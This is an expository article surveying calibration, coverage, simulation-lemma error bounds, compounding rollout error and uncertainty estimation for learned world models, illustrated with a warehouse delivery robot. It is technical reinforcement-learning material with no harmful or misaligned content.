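# Calibrated reliability scores and formal guarantees for learned world models

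## What is a learned world model, and what would a reliability score for it say?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do after an agent takes a given action. Robots use such models to compare movements before making one, and game-playing agents use them to practise without playing the actual game. Some predictions are wrong, and a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look acceptable. A reliability score is a number or a set, attached to the model or to one of its predictions, that indicates how wrong the prediction may be. If the score agreed with what happens in the real environment and could be used as a premise in a proof, then what was proved about the model would also hold for the environment. Work towards such scores comes from statistics, reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) and formal verification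 (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems).

The term "world model" has a narrow and a broad use. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning still use the term in roughly this narrow sense, to mean a learned rule for how the environment changes, usually with a predictor of rewards. Elsewhere in AI, the term also covers general-purpose simulators that support causal and counterfactual reasoning. The narrow use is more helpful for guarantees because a proof must be about a definite mathematical object.

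### The environment and the model of it

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an environment with an agent in it. For a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, the *state* $s$ is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed and the locations of workers and forklifts. An *action* $a$ is a command, such as turning left. The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and the *reward* $r(s, a)$ is a score for the step, perhaps +10 for a delivery and −100 for a collision. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps over which rewards are counted. If a task has no natural end, a *discount factor* $\gamma$ just below 1 is used instead, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state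 is known, earlier history does not improve predictions.

A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value, $J(\pi)$, is the total reward it collects on average. A world model replaces $P$ and $r$ with learned versions, $\widehat{P}$ and $\widehat{r}$. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the real environment and its model the same states, actions, starting conditions and horizon, so the two can differ only in transitions and rewards. The model gives its own estimate of a policy's value, $\widehat{J}(\pi)$. An engineer can compute this estimate easily, but $J(\pi)$ is the quantity that matters.

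In practice, a robot receives camera images rather than states. An *encoder* is a network that compresses each observation, often together with recent history, into a *latent state*, and the world model predicts from one latent state to the next. The latent state need not match the physical state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a latent state may predict delivery times well even if it no longer represents the forklift behind the shelves.

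To look more than one step ahead, the agent feeds the model's predicted latent state back into the model as if it were the real one, and repeats this for each further step. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a *rollout*. Errors can build up because each prediction after the first is based on an earlier prediction.

Three systems illustrate current practice. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 16 steps and handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration. With its discount factor of 0.997, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74% of its weight. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a pretrained image encoder, predicts how the encoded image will change under each action, and plans actions to reach a goal given as an image, without using a reward. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran,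 Bardes and colleagues, 2025) learned its encoder from over a million hours of internet video. Under 62 hours of robot video was then enough to train an action-conditioned predictor, which was used to move objects with robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data.

None of these planners takes into account a measured probability that a prediction is wrong. The closest example is in the V-JEPA 2 experiments, where Assran and colleagues capped each planned movement at about 13 centimetres because large movements were rare in the training data. The cap reflects a judgement about reliability, but they set it once by hand and applied it in every situation.

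### Calibration, coverage and guarantee

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction 1,000 times, and a forklift blocks the junction 100 of those times. Before each crossing, a model predicts "clear" or "blocked" and gives its confidence in that prediction.

| | Always "clear", at 90% | Usually right, at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 1,000 | 900 | 970 |
| Errors that the stated confidence implies | 100 | 1 |
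| Errors that occur | 100 | 30 |

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its predictions are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, perfect calibration requires $\Pr(\widehat{Y} = Y \mid \widehat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\widehat{Y}$ is the prediction, $\widehat{P}$ the confidence and $Y$ the outcome. The model in the left-hand column is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its output is the same whether or not a forklift is coming. The other model predicts much better, but anyone who relies on its confidence will plan for one error in a thousand predictions and get thirty.

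A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It is 0 for the left-hand model and 0.029 for the right-hand one. The right-hand model's error is only about three percentage points, but its failure rate is thirty times the stated one. This is a reason for caution with the measure where rare failures do the most harm.

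Both faults also occur in real models. Guo and colleagues compared a small, old image classifier with a 110-layer network on the same pictures. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old classifier's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Four years later, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't always bring overconfidence, and each model's calibration has to be measured.

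A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe a "climatological" forecaster who ignores the current state of the atmosphere and issues the long-run distribution of the weather every day. In their simulation, this forecaster passes the standard calibration check as well as an ideal forecaster does, but the forecasts are less *sharp*, meaning less narrow. The climatological forecaster's central 90% interval is about 1.4 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's. Gneiting et al. recommend requiring calibration first and then choosing the sharpest calibrated forecast.

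A world model that generates many possible futures is calibrated if those futures occur in the right proportions. Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CaliBench* with scenes whose true odds are known, such as dice, a roulette wheel and balls falling through pegs. They generated 32 videos per scene from each of six leading video models. Google's Veo 3.1 produced a legible die in all 32 videos, and it showed the same face every time. Its total variation distance from a fair die (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event) was 0.83, the maximum for a six-sided die. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 results are inconclusive because samples this small reveal only large deviations.

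*Coverage* applies the same idea to sets. Instead of predicting one stopping point for the robot, a model may predict an interval, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the true stopping point. At 90% coverage, about 900 of 1,000 stops fall inside their predicted intervals. An interval with high coverage can also be useless, since one as long as the aisle contains every possible stopping point. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that builds such sets from errors on held-out data, is the best-known way to obtain a chosen coverage.

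A *formal guarantee* is a statement about a system's behaviour, certain or probabilistic, that is proved under listed assumptions. For example, suppose a robot makes a delivery in ten steps. At each step, the model predicts a set of possible next states, and the robot takes only actions whose predicted set contains no collision. The robot can then collide only if the real next state falls outside the predicted set at least once. If the probability of such a miss is at most 1% at each step, the probability of at least one miss in ten steps is at most the sum of the ten probabilities, or 10%, whether or not the misses are independent. The delivery is therefore free of collisions with probability at least 90%.

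Over a hundred steps the same sum reaches 100%, and the bound becomes *vacuous*, meaning that it is still true but rules nothing out. Even the ten-step bound depends on the 1% figure being correct for the states the robot reaches and the actions it picks, and the proof cannot establish that.

### A proposal: world models that carry their own reliability measure

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes building that premise into the model itself. Delgrange envisions persistent, general-purpose world models that an agent can reuse from task to task. Each learned representation would carry "an explicit reliability measure" that links the model's accuracy to formal guarantees. Delgrange places the idea close to guaranteed safe AI, a wider programme that seeks proofs of safety for AI systems.

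The paper describes a loop that begins with a specification, a statement in formal logic of what the agent should do. Software turns the specification into a reward. While the agent learns to collect the reward, it learns a world model whose latent states form an *abstraction*, a simplified version of the environment that a verifier can analyse. The verifier might be a model checker, a program that works through the states of a model and computes whether, or with what probability, a specification holds. Its findings guide the agent or correct the policy. At any time, the verifier can issue a certificate that covers whether the specification holds in the abstraction and how good the abstraction is. The agent must be able to simulate the environment but doesn't need equations for it.

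Delgrange's running example is a delivery agent in a busy warehouse, whose specification is to eventually deliver the package and always avoid collisions with workers and other robots. The agent trains mostly in the main corridor, then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a source of high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and none appeared there during training. The agent will risk a collision unless the verifier marks the route as uncertified. The prediction alone doesn't reveal the danger, because a forecast of an empty shortcut looks the same whether it is based on a thousand visits or two.

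Delgrange argues that existing estimates of abstraction error do not handle this well. They are conservative, and they often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, but a learning agent keeps changing which parts of the environment it visits. Delgrange wants the estimates to update as data arrive and to act as "dynamic confidence radii". The agent may plan far ahead where the error bound is small, but should shorten its rollouts or call the verifier where the bound grows. If traffic in the warehouse shifts and the safety margin drops, the verifier could reject a risky policy change and redirect exploration.

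The paper is a research agenda, published in a conference track for speculative ideas. It gives no algorithm for computing the reliability measure, no theorem about it and no experiment. Delgrange cites earlier results as signs that the parts exist, including world models with measurable abstraction error and a deep-learning version of *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only when it provably does no worse than the old one. But he notes that this work offers no practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

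### Three demands on a score

A research agenda without an algorithm can still be tested once we know what an algorithm would have to do. The junction, the ten-step delivery and the shortcut between them suggest three requirements.

A reliability score must match real error frequencies, as well as being high where errors are large and low where they are small. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published world model on data from a four-legged robot. The model runs five predictors together and uses the spread of their predictions as its measure of uncertainty. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the spread ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was far too small. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, compared with about 68% for a spread of the right size. Such a spread might still be adequate for a planner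 that only needs to avoid the worst regions. The system's designers use it only as a penalty on reward, and the penalty's weight can absorb a constant factor. A proof, however, cannot use the spread because it depends on the actual size of the errors. The test covered one robot, one gait and one dataset, and Singh trained no policy, so the practical effect of the error remains unmeasured.

A score also has to hold for the states the agent will actually visit. A low, accurately measured error rate in the main corridor has no bearing on the shortcut if the agent starts using it only afterwards. Zhou and colleagues remark that a model trained alongside a policy is accurate only in the region that policy covered. Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this problem in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, using a version of DINO-WM and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They fitted prediction sets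 with 90% coverage on a sample weighted towards small movements, then tested them on one weighted towards large movements. Coverage fell to 55.0%, although only the mix of actions had changed and the network and physics were the same. They made the shift strong on purpose, but nothing in a search for high reward keeps a planner near the training data.

Finally, the score must enter a theorem about the real system. A heat map of confidence may help an operator, but it supports no proof until someone shows which quantity it bounds. Zhu and colleagues give an example of the required form. They prove that

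$$|J(\pi) - \widehat{J}(\pi)| \le \varepsilon(\pi),$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ adds up, over all steps, the average error in the reward and the average error in the transitions, with each transition error weighted by how much the predicted future rewards vary from state to state. Whoever can bound $\varepsilon(\pi)$ can turn a computation inside the model into a statement about the world. The averages, though, run over the states and actions that $\pi$ meets in the real environment. The theorem therefore takes the other two demands for granted: someone must know the true size of the errors, and know it in the places where the policy goes.

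### What carries the score

"Each learned representation" leaves open what exactly the measure attaches to, and the answer changes what the score can do.

A score for a whole model is a single figure, such as the average error on a test set or the results in *CaliBench*. It helps a buyer choose between models, but it cannot show how a model's reliability differs between the corridor and the shortcut.

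A score for a state, or for a state together with an action, can help decide how far ahead to plan. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) continues a rollout for as long as the model's uncertainty about the current state and action stays under a threshold, which is set from the model's uncertainties on the training data. This is close to what Delgrange wants for planning horizons, except that the uncertainty only correlates with the error and does not bound it. Scores can also apply to parts of a predicted scene. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes video models that estimate their own uncertainty and can locate the hallucinated parts of a prediction. Their estimates were well calibrated on held-out recordings of robot manipulation.

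Good scores for single steps do not guarantee a good score for a whole trajectory. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that risk estimates for hospital patients were best calibrated one step from real data, and that calibration error generally grew as the model continued from its own predictions. A certificate for a ten-step delivery therefore needs either a score for the whole rollout or a rule, like the sum used above, for combining ten scores into one.

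The last candidate is the decision. An agent rarely needs to know everything about the future; it needs to know whether one course of action beats another. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in the transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions when they are nearly tied, and that the largest possible error can leave the value of every policy untouched when it concerns something irrelevant. They therefore score a comparison. If $\pi_0$ is the present policy and $\pi_1$ the proposed one, the real gain is at least the predicted gain minus both errors:

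$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_0) \ge \widehat{J}(\pi_1) - \widehat{J}(\pi_0) - \varepsilon(\pi_1) - \varepsilon(\pi_0).$$

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its certificate compares the model's predicted improvement with an allowance for model error and limited data. It also compares the planner with each of a set of fixed actions.

In the warehouse, suppose the model predicts that the shortcut is worth 5 points more than the corridor, with an error bound of 1 point for the familiar corridor and 8 for the shortcut. The guaranteed gain is 5 − 1 − 8 = −4, so the shortcut stays uncertified, though it may still be the better route. To find out, the agent would have to gather evidence only about the shortcut.

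## How does a prediction error become a wrong conclusion?

The error bounds in the shortcut example, 1 point for the corridor and 8 for the shortcut, apply to the value of a whole policy. But a world model makes mistakes one step at a time, by predicting a wrong reward or a wrong probability for a next state. The *simulation lemma* turns a limit on these one-step mistakes into a limit on the error in value. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma to prove that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in an unfamiliar environment in a reasonable number of steps. The agent keeps a model of the states it has visited often, and the lemma determines how many visits it needs before it can plan with that model.

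Their version limits the error for each possible next state separately, so the accuracy it requires rises with the number of states. This makes it unusable for camera images. Later versions measure the error of the whole distribution over next states at once, so the required accuracy no longer rises with the number of states.

### From one step to a whole policy

Take a policy $\pi$, and let $V_t(s)$ be the reward it collects on average in the real environment from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$. Let $\widehat{V}_t(s)$ be the same quantity computed inside the model. If $a$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in $s$, the value of $s$ is the reward for this step plus the average value of the next state:

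$$V_t(s) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

The model obeys the same equation with $\widehat{r}$, $\widehat{P}$ and $\widehat{V}$. Subtract the model's equation from the real one, then add and subtract $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\widehat{V}_{t+1}(s')$, which is the model's valuation of the next states that really occur. This gives

$$V_t(s) - \widehat{V}_t(s) = \Delta_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[V_{t+1}(s') - \widehat{V}_{t+1}(s')\bigr],$$

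$$\Delta_t(s,a) = r(s,a) - \widehat{r}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bigl[P(s' \mid s,a) - \widehat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]\,\widehat{V}_{t+1}(s').$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the error that a single prediction introduces. The other sum is the original gap in value one step later, averaged over the states to which the real environment leads. It expands in the same way, step after step, until the horizon, where no reward remains and the gap is zero. Averaging over starting states yields the identity that Zhu and colleagues prove:

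$$J(\pi) - \widehat{J}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mu_t^{\pi}}\bigl[\Delta_t(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\mu_t^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states and actions that $\pi$ meets at step $t$ in the real environment. So far this is exact. The model's error about a policy is the sum of its one-step errors, weighted by its own value function and averaged over the places the policy really goes.

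The weighting matters because equal errors in probability can produce very different errors in value. Suppose the model predicts that a junction is certainly clear, when a forklift blocks it 10% of the time. If a clear junction is worth 10 points to the model and a collision −100, then $\Delta_t = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) - 10 = -11$. Now suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time about which of two empty aisles the robot will enter, and the aisles are worth 10 and 9 points. The error in value is then only 0.1 points, 110 times smaller than the error at the junction.

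To get from the identity to a usable bound, one needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. *Total variation*, which the dice test used, takes the largest gap over all events $B$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

The total variation between $P$ and $\widehat{P}$ is 0.1 for both the junction and the aisles. The averages of $\widehat{V}_{t+1}$ under $P$ and $\widehat{P}$ can differ by at most the total variation times the range of $\widehat{V}_{t+1}$ (its highest value minus its lowest). Replacing each transition term with this product gives the bound $\varepsilon(\pi)$ from the previous section. The replacement loses some information because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the identity but always add up in the bound.

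### What a 1% error costs

Nobody knows the true error at every state that a policy will visit. The simplest remedy is to assume one limit that holds everywhere. Let the reward error be at most $\varepsilon_r$ and the total variation at most $\varepsilon_p$ for every state and action, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. After step $t$, at most $H-t-1$ rewards remain, so the value of the next state ranges over at most $(H-t-1)R_{\max}$. The numbers $H-1, H-2, \dots, 0$ add up to $H(H-1)/2$, and therefore

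$$|J(\pi) - \widehat{J}(\pi)| \le H\varepsilon_r + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_p.$$

The transition-error term grows with the square of the horizon because a transition error can affect every reward that follows it, while a reward error affects only one step.

Suppose a model's rewards are exact and at most 1 per step, and its transition error is 1%. Over 50 steps, its estimate of a policy's total reward is off by at most $1225 \times 0.01 = 12.25$, out of a possible 50. Over 100 steps the bound is 49.5 out of 100, so a policy that earns 60 in the model is guaranteed only to earn at least 10.5 in reality.

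To guarantee the value to within 1% of the possible total at 100 steps, the bound must be at most 1, which requires $\varepsilon_p \le 1/4950$, or about 0.02%. This is roughly fifty times stricter than a 1% error. In the small finite tasks where Zhu and colleagues estimate transition probabilities by counting outcomes, the maximum error they can guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so a fiftyfold improvement would take about 2,500 times as much data.

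Part of the problem lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument lets the model misplace a fresh $\varepsilon_p$ of probability at every step, so that over a long horizon the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At least $(1-\varepsilon_p)^t$ of it survives after $t$ steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, this leads to

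$$|J(\pi) - \widehat{J}(\pi)| \le H - (1-\varepsilon_r)\,\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon_p)^H}{\varepsilon_p}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for a transition error of 1% and exact rewards.

| Steps, and largest possible total | Usual bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 12.25 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 199 | 113 |

No tighter bound can be derived from $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_r$ alone. Lobel and Parr give an example where the error equals the bound: a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model each step leads with probability $\varepsilon_p$ to a state that gives no reward. Their improvement is largest where the guarantee is weak anyway. For very small errors the two formulas give nearly the same result, and a 1% guarantee over 100 steps still requires an error of about 0.02%.

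Discounting does not help much. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible discounted total is about 333. For a 1% transition error, the usual bound on the error in that total is about 1,108, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible total. Lobel and Parr's formula gives a bound of 256, or 77% of the largest possible total.

Shorter rollouts have smaller error bounds, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the quadratic growth as the reason that some methods stop after fewer than ten steps. But an agent that stops early needs an estimate of the remaining reward. Zhu and colleagues show that the error of that estimate has to be added to the bound, so a short rollout provides no guarantee for the full task unless that error is also bounded.

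The error grows quadratically partly because the possible total reward also grows with the horizon. As a share of that total, the error grows linearly. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes linear growth as the best one can hope for in general. When a task gives a single reward of at most 1 at the end, the growth is linear without this division. For such tasks, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the error in value by the error in judging the final state plus $\min(1, H\varepsilon_p)$. With a 1% error per step, the bound guarantees nothing after 100 steps, as with the warehouse delivery.

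These figures are all worst cases. A real model's errors may be small in the states the policy visits, or may cancel out, but a proof can rely on this only if someone has shown it. The survey notes that even the uniform limit on error is hard to check, because training measures the average error over the data, while the lemma needs the maximum over all states and actions.

### Measuring how far off a prediction is

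Total variation has a serious weakness for robots because it ignores how far a prediction is from the truth. Suppose the robot stops at 2.00 metres and the model predicts 2.01 metres with certainty. The event "stops at exactly 2.01 metres" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality, so the total variation is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a stop in another building. Any model that outputs a single point in a continuous space has this problem unless it is exactly right.

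The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the least average distance one must move the grains to turn one pile into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{j}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim j}\,[d(x,y)],$$

where $d$ is the distance between states and $j$ ranges over all ways of pairing outcomes of $P$ with outcomes of $Q$. For the robot it is 1 centimetre. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this distance with a similar example, an environment that randomly shifts the state up or down by $c_1$ and a model that shifts it by $c_2$. The total variation can be 1 however close the two numbers are, but the Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$.

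A prediction that is 1 centimetre off tells us nothing about value until we know how much the value can change within a centimetre. A function $f$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,d(x,y)$ for every pair of points, so $L$ limits how steep it can be. If $\widehat{V}_{t+1}$ has Lipschitz constant $L_{t+1}$, a wrong transition at step $t$ changes the value by at most

$$L_{t+1}\,W(P,\widehat{P}),$$

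and this product can take the place of total variation times range in the bound $\varepsilon(\pi)$.

In an open aisle, the value might change by at most 5 points per metre, so a 1-centimetre prediction error changes it by at most 0.05 points. At the edge of a shelf, the value may fall from 10 to −100 within a millimetre. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 110,000 points per metre, and the bound for the same prediction error is at least 1,100 points, ten times the real difference. If the value jumps, no finite constant exists, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable". The assumption is awkward for safety because collision penalties tend to change this abruptly.

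The choice of distance may also partly explain why long rollouts have a poor reputation. According to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding*, the trouble may come less from accumulating errors than from measuring one-step error in a different distance from the one the theory uses. A network can have a low training loss and still have a large error in the lemma's distance.

### Small errors that matter and large errors that don't

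Zhu and colleagues use two small examples to prove that a tiny prediction error can reverse a decision and that the largest possible error can be harmless. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward if the chosen action succeeds.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability of success | 50% | 49% |
| Predicted probability of success | 50% | 51% |

The total variation error is zero for A and 2% for B, yet the model ranks B above A and the agent chooses the wrong action. The closer the two actions are in value, the smaller the error needed to reverse their ranking.

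The wrong choice loses only 1% of the reward here. In general, a policy that is best in the model falls short of the best real policy by at most the sum of the two policies' value errors. But that sum can be large over a long horizon. With a 1% transition error and 100 steps, the usual bound allows a loss of 99 points out of 100. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, the choice is correct if the best option leads the next by more than twice the value error. Whether an error is acceptable therefore depends on the margin between the options, and Zhu and colleagues base their method for approving decisions on that margin.

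In the other case, the next state records whether a delivery succeeds and whether a ceiling lamp is lit. (The lamp replaces an abstract variable in the original.) Action A succeeds 25% of the time and action B 75%, both in reality and in the model. The lamp is always off in reality and always on in the model, so every next state the model predicts is impossible and the total variation is 1, the maximum. The reward depends only on the delivery, so $\widehat{V}$ does not depend on the lamp, $\Delta_t$ is zero, and every policy's value in the model is exactly right.

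A score based on total variation would reject this model, even though the model is perfect for the task. It would no longer be perfect if the next task were switching off the lamps. Bisimulation distances, which compare states by the rewards and transitions they lead to, are meant to ignore such differences. But a model that has to serve many tasks, as Delgrange proposes, cannot safely ignore many of these differences.

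### When errors grow and when they fade

In the simulation lemma, any probability the model misplaces counts as lost for good. In physical systems, early errors often shrink. A ball that rolls into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so an early error about its position disappears. But an early error about the angle of a pencil balanced on its tip grows as the pencil falls.

Asadi and colleagues make this precise. Let $w$ be the largest one-step error in Wasserstein distance over all states and actions, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, in the environment or in the model, whichever is smaller. At each step, the error already present grows by a factor of at most $K$, and the new prediction adds at most $w$. For a fixed sequence of $n$ actions, the total error is at most

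$$w\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

With $w$ equal to 1 centimetre, the bound behaves as follows.

| Steps | $K = 0.9$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 12 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

If $K$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $w/(1-K)$, however long the rollout. If $K$ is above 1, better one-step predictions extend the rollout only a little. At $K = 1.1$, a model that is ten times as accurate can predict only about 24 steps further before it reaches the same error.

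Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, saw this pattern when they trained neural networks on simple simulated systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems, the rollout error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it grew too fast to compute. Across their tests, the system's dynamics influenced long-range error more than the data or the training method did.

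Training still affects how quickly errors grow. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models of the same four-legged robot on a held-out recording. Both predicted the joint angles to within about 0.03 radians for 32 steps. The model trained with a fixed rollout length then diverged, and its predicted pose had collapsed by step 96. The model whose rollout length varied with its uncertainty during training was still within about 0.08 radians after 160 steps. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that one model had relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially over long rollouts, while the error of three other models grew less. A model with a better one-step score can therefore be a worse choice for long-range planning.

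A collapse isn't inevitable, either. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a published latent world model with a baseline that predicts no movement. Each planning step covers five environment steps. The model's error was 6.6% of the baseline's after one planning step and 18.9% after fifteen. The planner looked only five planning steps ahead, well within the range where the predictions held up.

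### Trust horizons

If rollout error grows at a measurable rate, one can calculate how many steps a model is good for. A *trust horizon* is the number of steps over which the error stays within a chosen tolerance. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, estimates it for latent world models from the curve

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}(H) = \hat{\delta}\,\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e^{\hat{\lambda} t}.$$

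This is Asadi and colleagues' series with $K = e^{\hat{\lambda}}$. The one-step error $\hat{\delta}$ is a median over held-out data, and $\hat{\lambda}$ is estimated from how strongly the predictor enlarges small disturbances. The trust horizon is the largest $H$ for which the curve stays below the tolerance.

Neither estimate is an upper limit, so the curve alone guarantees nothing. Wang therefore compares the calculated horizons with horizons measured in real rollouts, and uses conformal prediction to find a safety factor for multiplying the curve. The factor is meant to keep the certified horizon no longer than the true one in at least 90% of new audits like the old ones. It was 1.0, because the raw curve was already conservative enough.

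Across 50 audits, the certified horizon never exceeded the measured one, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The median certified horizon was 0.67 of the measured one, so the certificates were still informative. But all the horizons were between one and eight steps. Wang describes the tasks as mostly neutral, meaning that $\hat{\lambda}$ is close to 0, yet the median estimates in the audits were around 0.2. At that rate, the accumulated error would be about 18 times the one-step error after eight steps and about 100,000 times after fifty.

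A model is *equivariant* under rotation if turning the scene and the action turns the prediction by the same amount. Wang's main theorem is that a trust horizon checked for such a model in one orientation holds in all orientations if the environment has the same symmetry. In a test with simulated 3D objects, three equivariant models calibrated in one direction had valid horizons in every direction. Of three ordinary models, one violated its certificate in 40% of checks, one was safe but had less informative horizons, and one failed in training. But ordinary models did just as well in a flat, symmetric test environment.

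*Certified World Models* (2026) applies a related certificate to a public pretrained model and compares the result with how fast trajectories diverge in the true environment.

Wang states that the certificate is an audit of the situations measured, not a guarantee about every state the system could reach. The tolerance is a distance between latent states, so a proof about reward would also need a Lipschitz constant for the value function.

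Wang's results give little support for using a trust horizon to decide how far ahead to plan. With the first trained model, planning worked best at three to four steps, which is where the error crossed the tolerance. Wang found no such link across ten models, though ten are too few to rule one out. Three of them failed at every planning length, and the best length for the others ranged from two to eight steps. Wang did find a likely reason for the poor planning. Setting all the actions to zero left the one-step error unchanged, so the predictor had hardly learned to use them. Such a model can stay within its error tolerance and still be of little help in choosing actions.

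## Can a neural world model estimate its own uncertainty?

The bounds in the previous section assume we know the size of the prediction error. Testing the model on held-out data can measure the error in situations like those in the data, but an agent that turns into an unfamiliar aisle needs an estimate before it sees what happens. The usual approach is to have the model output an estimate of its own error with each prediction.

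### Noise in the world and gaps in the data

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, or from details missing from the model's inputs. If forklifts block the junction on 10% of crossings and the inputs contain no advance sign of them, even a perfect model can only predict a 10% chance of a blockage. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect training. Two visits to the shortcut with no forklift in sight are consistent with forklifts never using that aisle, but also with their using it every hour. The dice and roulette tests of Sadeghi and colleagues concern only aleatoric uncertainty.

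The distinction matters because an agent can only allow for noise, perhaps by slowing down at the junction, but it can reduce epistemic uncertainty by collecting data. Many researchers therefore define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves by counterexample that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure. In the warehouse, suppose all the training data come from the corridor, forklifts are equally likely to use the shortcut or not, and nothing in the corridor indicates which. A million more trips along the corridor would leave the uncertainty about the shortcut at exactly one bit, while a single informative visit to the shortcut would remove it. An agent that responds to a high epistemic score by collecting more of its usual data would therefore learn nothing about the shortcut.

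### How the estimators work

The simplest estimator is a *predicted variance*. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed outcome $y$, which for a Gaussian distribution is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

The first term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the second penalises a large variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error for that kind of input. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to produce a map of aleatoric uncertainty for each predicted video frame. A second model then generates varied content only where the map shows high uncertainty, such as in background that a moving object uncovers.

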